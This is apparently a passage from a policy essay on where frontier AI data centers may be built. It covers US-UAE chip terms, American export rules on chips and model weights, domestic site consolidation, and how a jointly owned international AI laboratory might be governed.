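### What the United States and the UAE agreed

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centers. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In return, the UAE got access to Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology.

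The detailed terms for chips are in a US rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It lets three groups receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
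- **Two Emirati companies**, G42 and Core42, until April 6, 2027. After that they must have become American companies or apply for a new approval.

Anyone not on the list must get a license or ask to be added. The US Commerce Department then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE to watch for diversion.

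The rule limits who may have the chips, which is a sensible way to stop their resale to China, but it doesn't set a security level for the buildings or specify which models may run in them. An approved company could meet the rule's terms and still keep a frontier model's weights in a poorly protected data center. The approval for G42 and Core42 has an expiry date, which gives Washington some leverage to require a particular level of security in the next approval, much as IAPS suggests.

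The UAE is attractive as a host partly because state-backed bodies plan its power plants, transmission lines and much of the electricity demand together. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year at full load, almost three times as much as all the country's data centers use now. The full 5-gigawatt campus would raise national electricity consumption by about a quarter. To help supply the first phase, the UAE is building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centers and a solar and battery project that should deliver another gigawatt around the clock from 2027.

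Much of the campus is still only a plan. The first chips had arrived by May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In August, an executive at Khazna, which is building the campus, said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and that the company would hand over capacity in 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In October, The National reported less certainty about how far the first phase had progressed and said that everything after it was still at the planning stage.

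The UAE's response to Iranian attacks shows how a host's needs can conflict with a developer's. Splitting the campus into smaller sites would make it harder to destroy in one strike. But each site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and training would be less efficient if the chips were farther apart. Splitting the campus would also mean more copies of the weights and more staff with access to them. Brookings adds that no agreement with a host can guarantee a data center's physical safety.

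### American rules on chips and weights

The United States briefly had a rule meant to keep most AI data centers at home and in allied countries, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule" in January 2025. It required a license to export advanced chips anywhere, with an exception for 18 allies and partners. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, faced national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared this to wartime rationing.

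Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a rule for companies that wanted permission to build data centers almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. These limits would have stopped a single host from gaining much leverage. The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models.

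The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but did not repeal it. The administration called the rule too bureaucratic, and industry and American allies had protested against it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review new regulations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. Companies therefore operated for about 18 months under a rule that was in effect but not enforced.

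The Commerce Department finally repealed it on November 19, 2026, in a rule that also removed the control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by destination | License needed worldwide, with exceptions for allies and small orders | License needed for about 45 countries, with exceptions |
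| National caps | Yes, for dozens of countries | No |
| Minimum share of chips in the US and partner countries | 75% for companies with worldwide permission | None |
| Weights of the most advanced closed models | License needed | No general control aimed at weights |

The new rule depends more on who uses the chips than on where they are. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing one cluster among several buildings. Under the assumptions used earlier for inspections, 750 H100s could still complete a run of 10^24 operations,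 the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 16 days.

The rule also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think their imports are more likely to be diverted. US-based companies are exempt there but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This favors American-owned data centers in these countries over locally owned ones.

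Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Courts may have to decide whether the department can require these licenses. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The department also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access.

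The United States has no general control on weights, but it has restricted individual models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own staff in the United States, could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Officials worried that users could get around the safeguards on Fable, the public version, and use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

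Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two parts of the government's legal position as new: that the department can control a model itself, and that giving someone access to the model counts as an export. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the department allowed some trusted organizations to use Mythos two weeks later and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. A company planning a data center abroad and its host state therefore can't be sure which models the company will be allowed to run there.

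### Moving chips and finding sites at home

Consolidation within a country also needs consent. MIRI's draft treaty would make the owners of many small clusters move their chips into larger facilities. In the United States, the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Confiscating chips would clearly raise this issue, but it is less clear what the government would owe if owners still owned the chips and could use them remotely.

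Suppose a company has 500 H100s and rents them out for an invented price of $2 an hour each. If a move takes them offline for two weeks, the company loses $336,000, plus the cost of transport. Buying the chips at the 2025 price would cost about $15.5 million. Paying owners for the interruption would therefore be fairly cheap, and generous payments would encourage them to declare their chips. But a treaty that banned the most profitable kinds of training might cost the company far more than the move, and the company might not be entitled to compensation for that loss.

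The larger facilities would need sites, but communities object to data centers because the centers use a lot of electricity and water, may raise local power prices and create few permanent jobs. Some American counties have already stopped approving new ones. Brookings reports that bills for statewide pauses have support from both parties in some states, and that some governors want new taxes on the electricity data centers use.

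Fewer sites would mean fewer local disputes, but each would be harder to win because one community would have to accept a huge power demand and perhaps the risk of attack. South Carolina welcomed a plutonium fuel plant for its jobs, then sued when the plant failed and the plutonium remained in the state. A government that wants a community to accept a secured AI site could pay for new power lines itself and set penalties in advance for breaking its promises.

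### What an international site would need

The export rules and the American terms for the UAE are in force, but an international site for frontier AI is still a proposal. Scher and colleagues' plan would leave chips under national ownership and have the coalition monitor them, but they list a joint global project as one alternative. Governments that preferred a joint laboratory would have to settle at least four questions.

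If the laboratory were in the United States or China, the host could take it over in a crisis, and the other members could do little to stop it. A small neutral country would be less able to misuse the laboratory, but also less able to defend it. Splitting the laboratory between two countries, with each site able to run the model, would weaken either host's control but add a second site to guard. The laboratory could also generate its own electricity so that the host could not shut it down by cutting the power.

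The members could own everything jointly, as the member states of CERN, the European physics laboratory, do. Or each could own its part, as on the International Space Station, where the partners keep control of the modules they supplied. Separate ownership suits chips better than weights. Five governments can each own a fifth of the chips, but a model needs all its weights to work, so they would have to control it jointly, for example by splitting the encryption key.

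CERN's agreements with its two hosts protect its premises from entry without permission. A joint AI laboratory would need similar protection, while still letting in inspectors from its members. It would also need a promise from the country that supplied the chips, because the November rule applies to American chips already installed abroad if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). An international laboratory that used Nvidia chips and had Chinese members could therefore need US permission to operate, even if the host had given up all its powers over the site.

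Partners can leave the International Space Station agreement with a year's notice. A government leaving a joint AI laboratory could take back its chips or their value, but it might also demand a copy of the model it had helped pay for. Handing over a copy would end joint control of the model, and the threat to leave with one could give every member a veto. The founding agreement should therefore give a departing member money but not a copy of the weights. The remaining members would then issue new shares of the key only to each other.

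Kazakhstan's agreement to host the IAEA's fuel bank set similar terms for owning, guarding and transporting uranium, but ordinary reactor fuel is much less valuable to a host than a frontier model would be.

### Countries without a site

Most countries would not host a secured site under any of these plans. They would probably worry most about whether they could still use the models. In June, foreign companies lost access to Mythos and Fable because the US government sent a letter to an American company. Governments that rely on such models for hospitals or cyber defense could lose them in the same way. Americans also lost access to Mythos and Fable, but they can vote for a government that handles the next case differently.

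A country that hosts a data center might be little better protected than its neighbors against losing access to a closed model. A data center in Abu Dhabi full of licensed chips could not have offered Fable in late June either, though it could have kept running an open-weight model as long as it had power. For countries that mainly fear being cut off, a modest data center with a good open model may be a better investment than competing to host the strongest closed one, even if the open model is several months behind.

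Countries without a site would also have little say. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to sit with the United States and China on the executive council in MIRI's draft. They would encourage the rest to join the agreement by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use sanctions if necessary. South Africa has objected that the nuclear treaty lets the countries with the most of a dangerous technology decide who else can be trusted with it. Governments in Brazil or India could reasonably make the same objection here.

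The allies' protests against the diffusion rule suggest that such objections can affect policy, at least when they come from countries that also buy American chips. Other countries would find an agreement easier to accept if it guaranteed them a fixed share of computing power at a published price, and if neither host could withdraw that share without the consent of a body on which those countries had votes. They would also need a way to enforce the guarantee. If they held shares of the model's key, they could block the model's use when a host broke its promise, although the shares would not give them a working model of their own.
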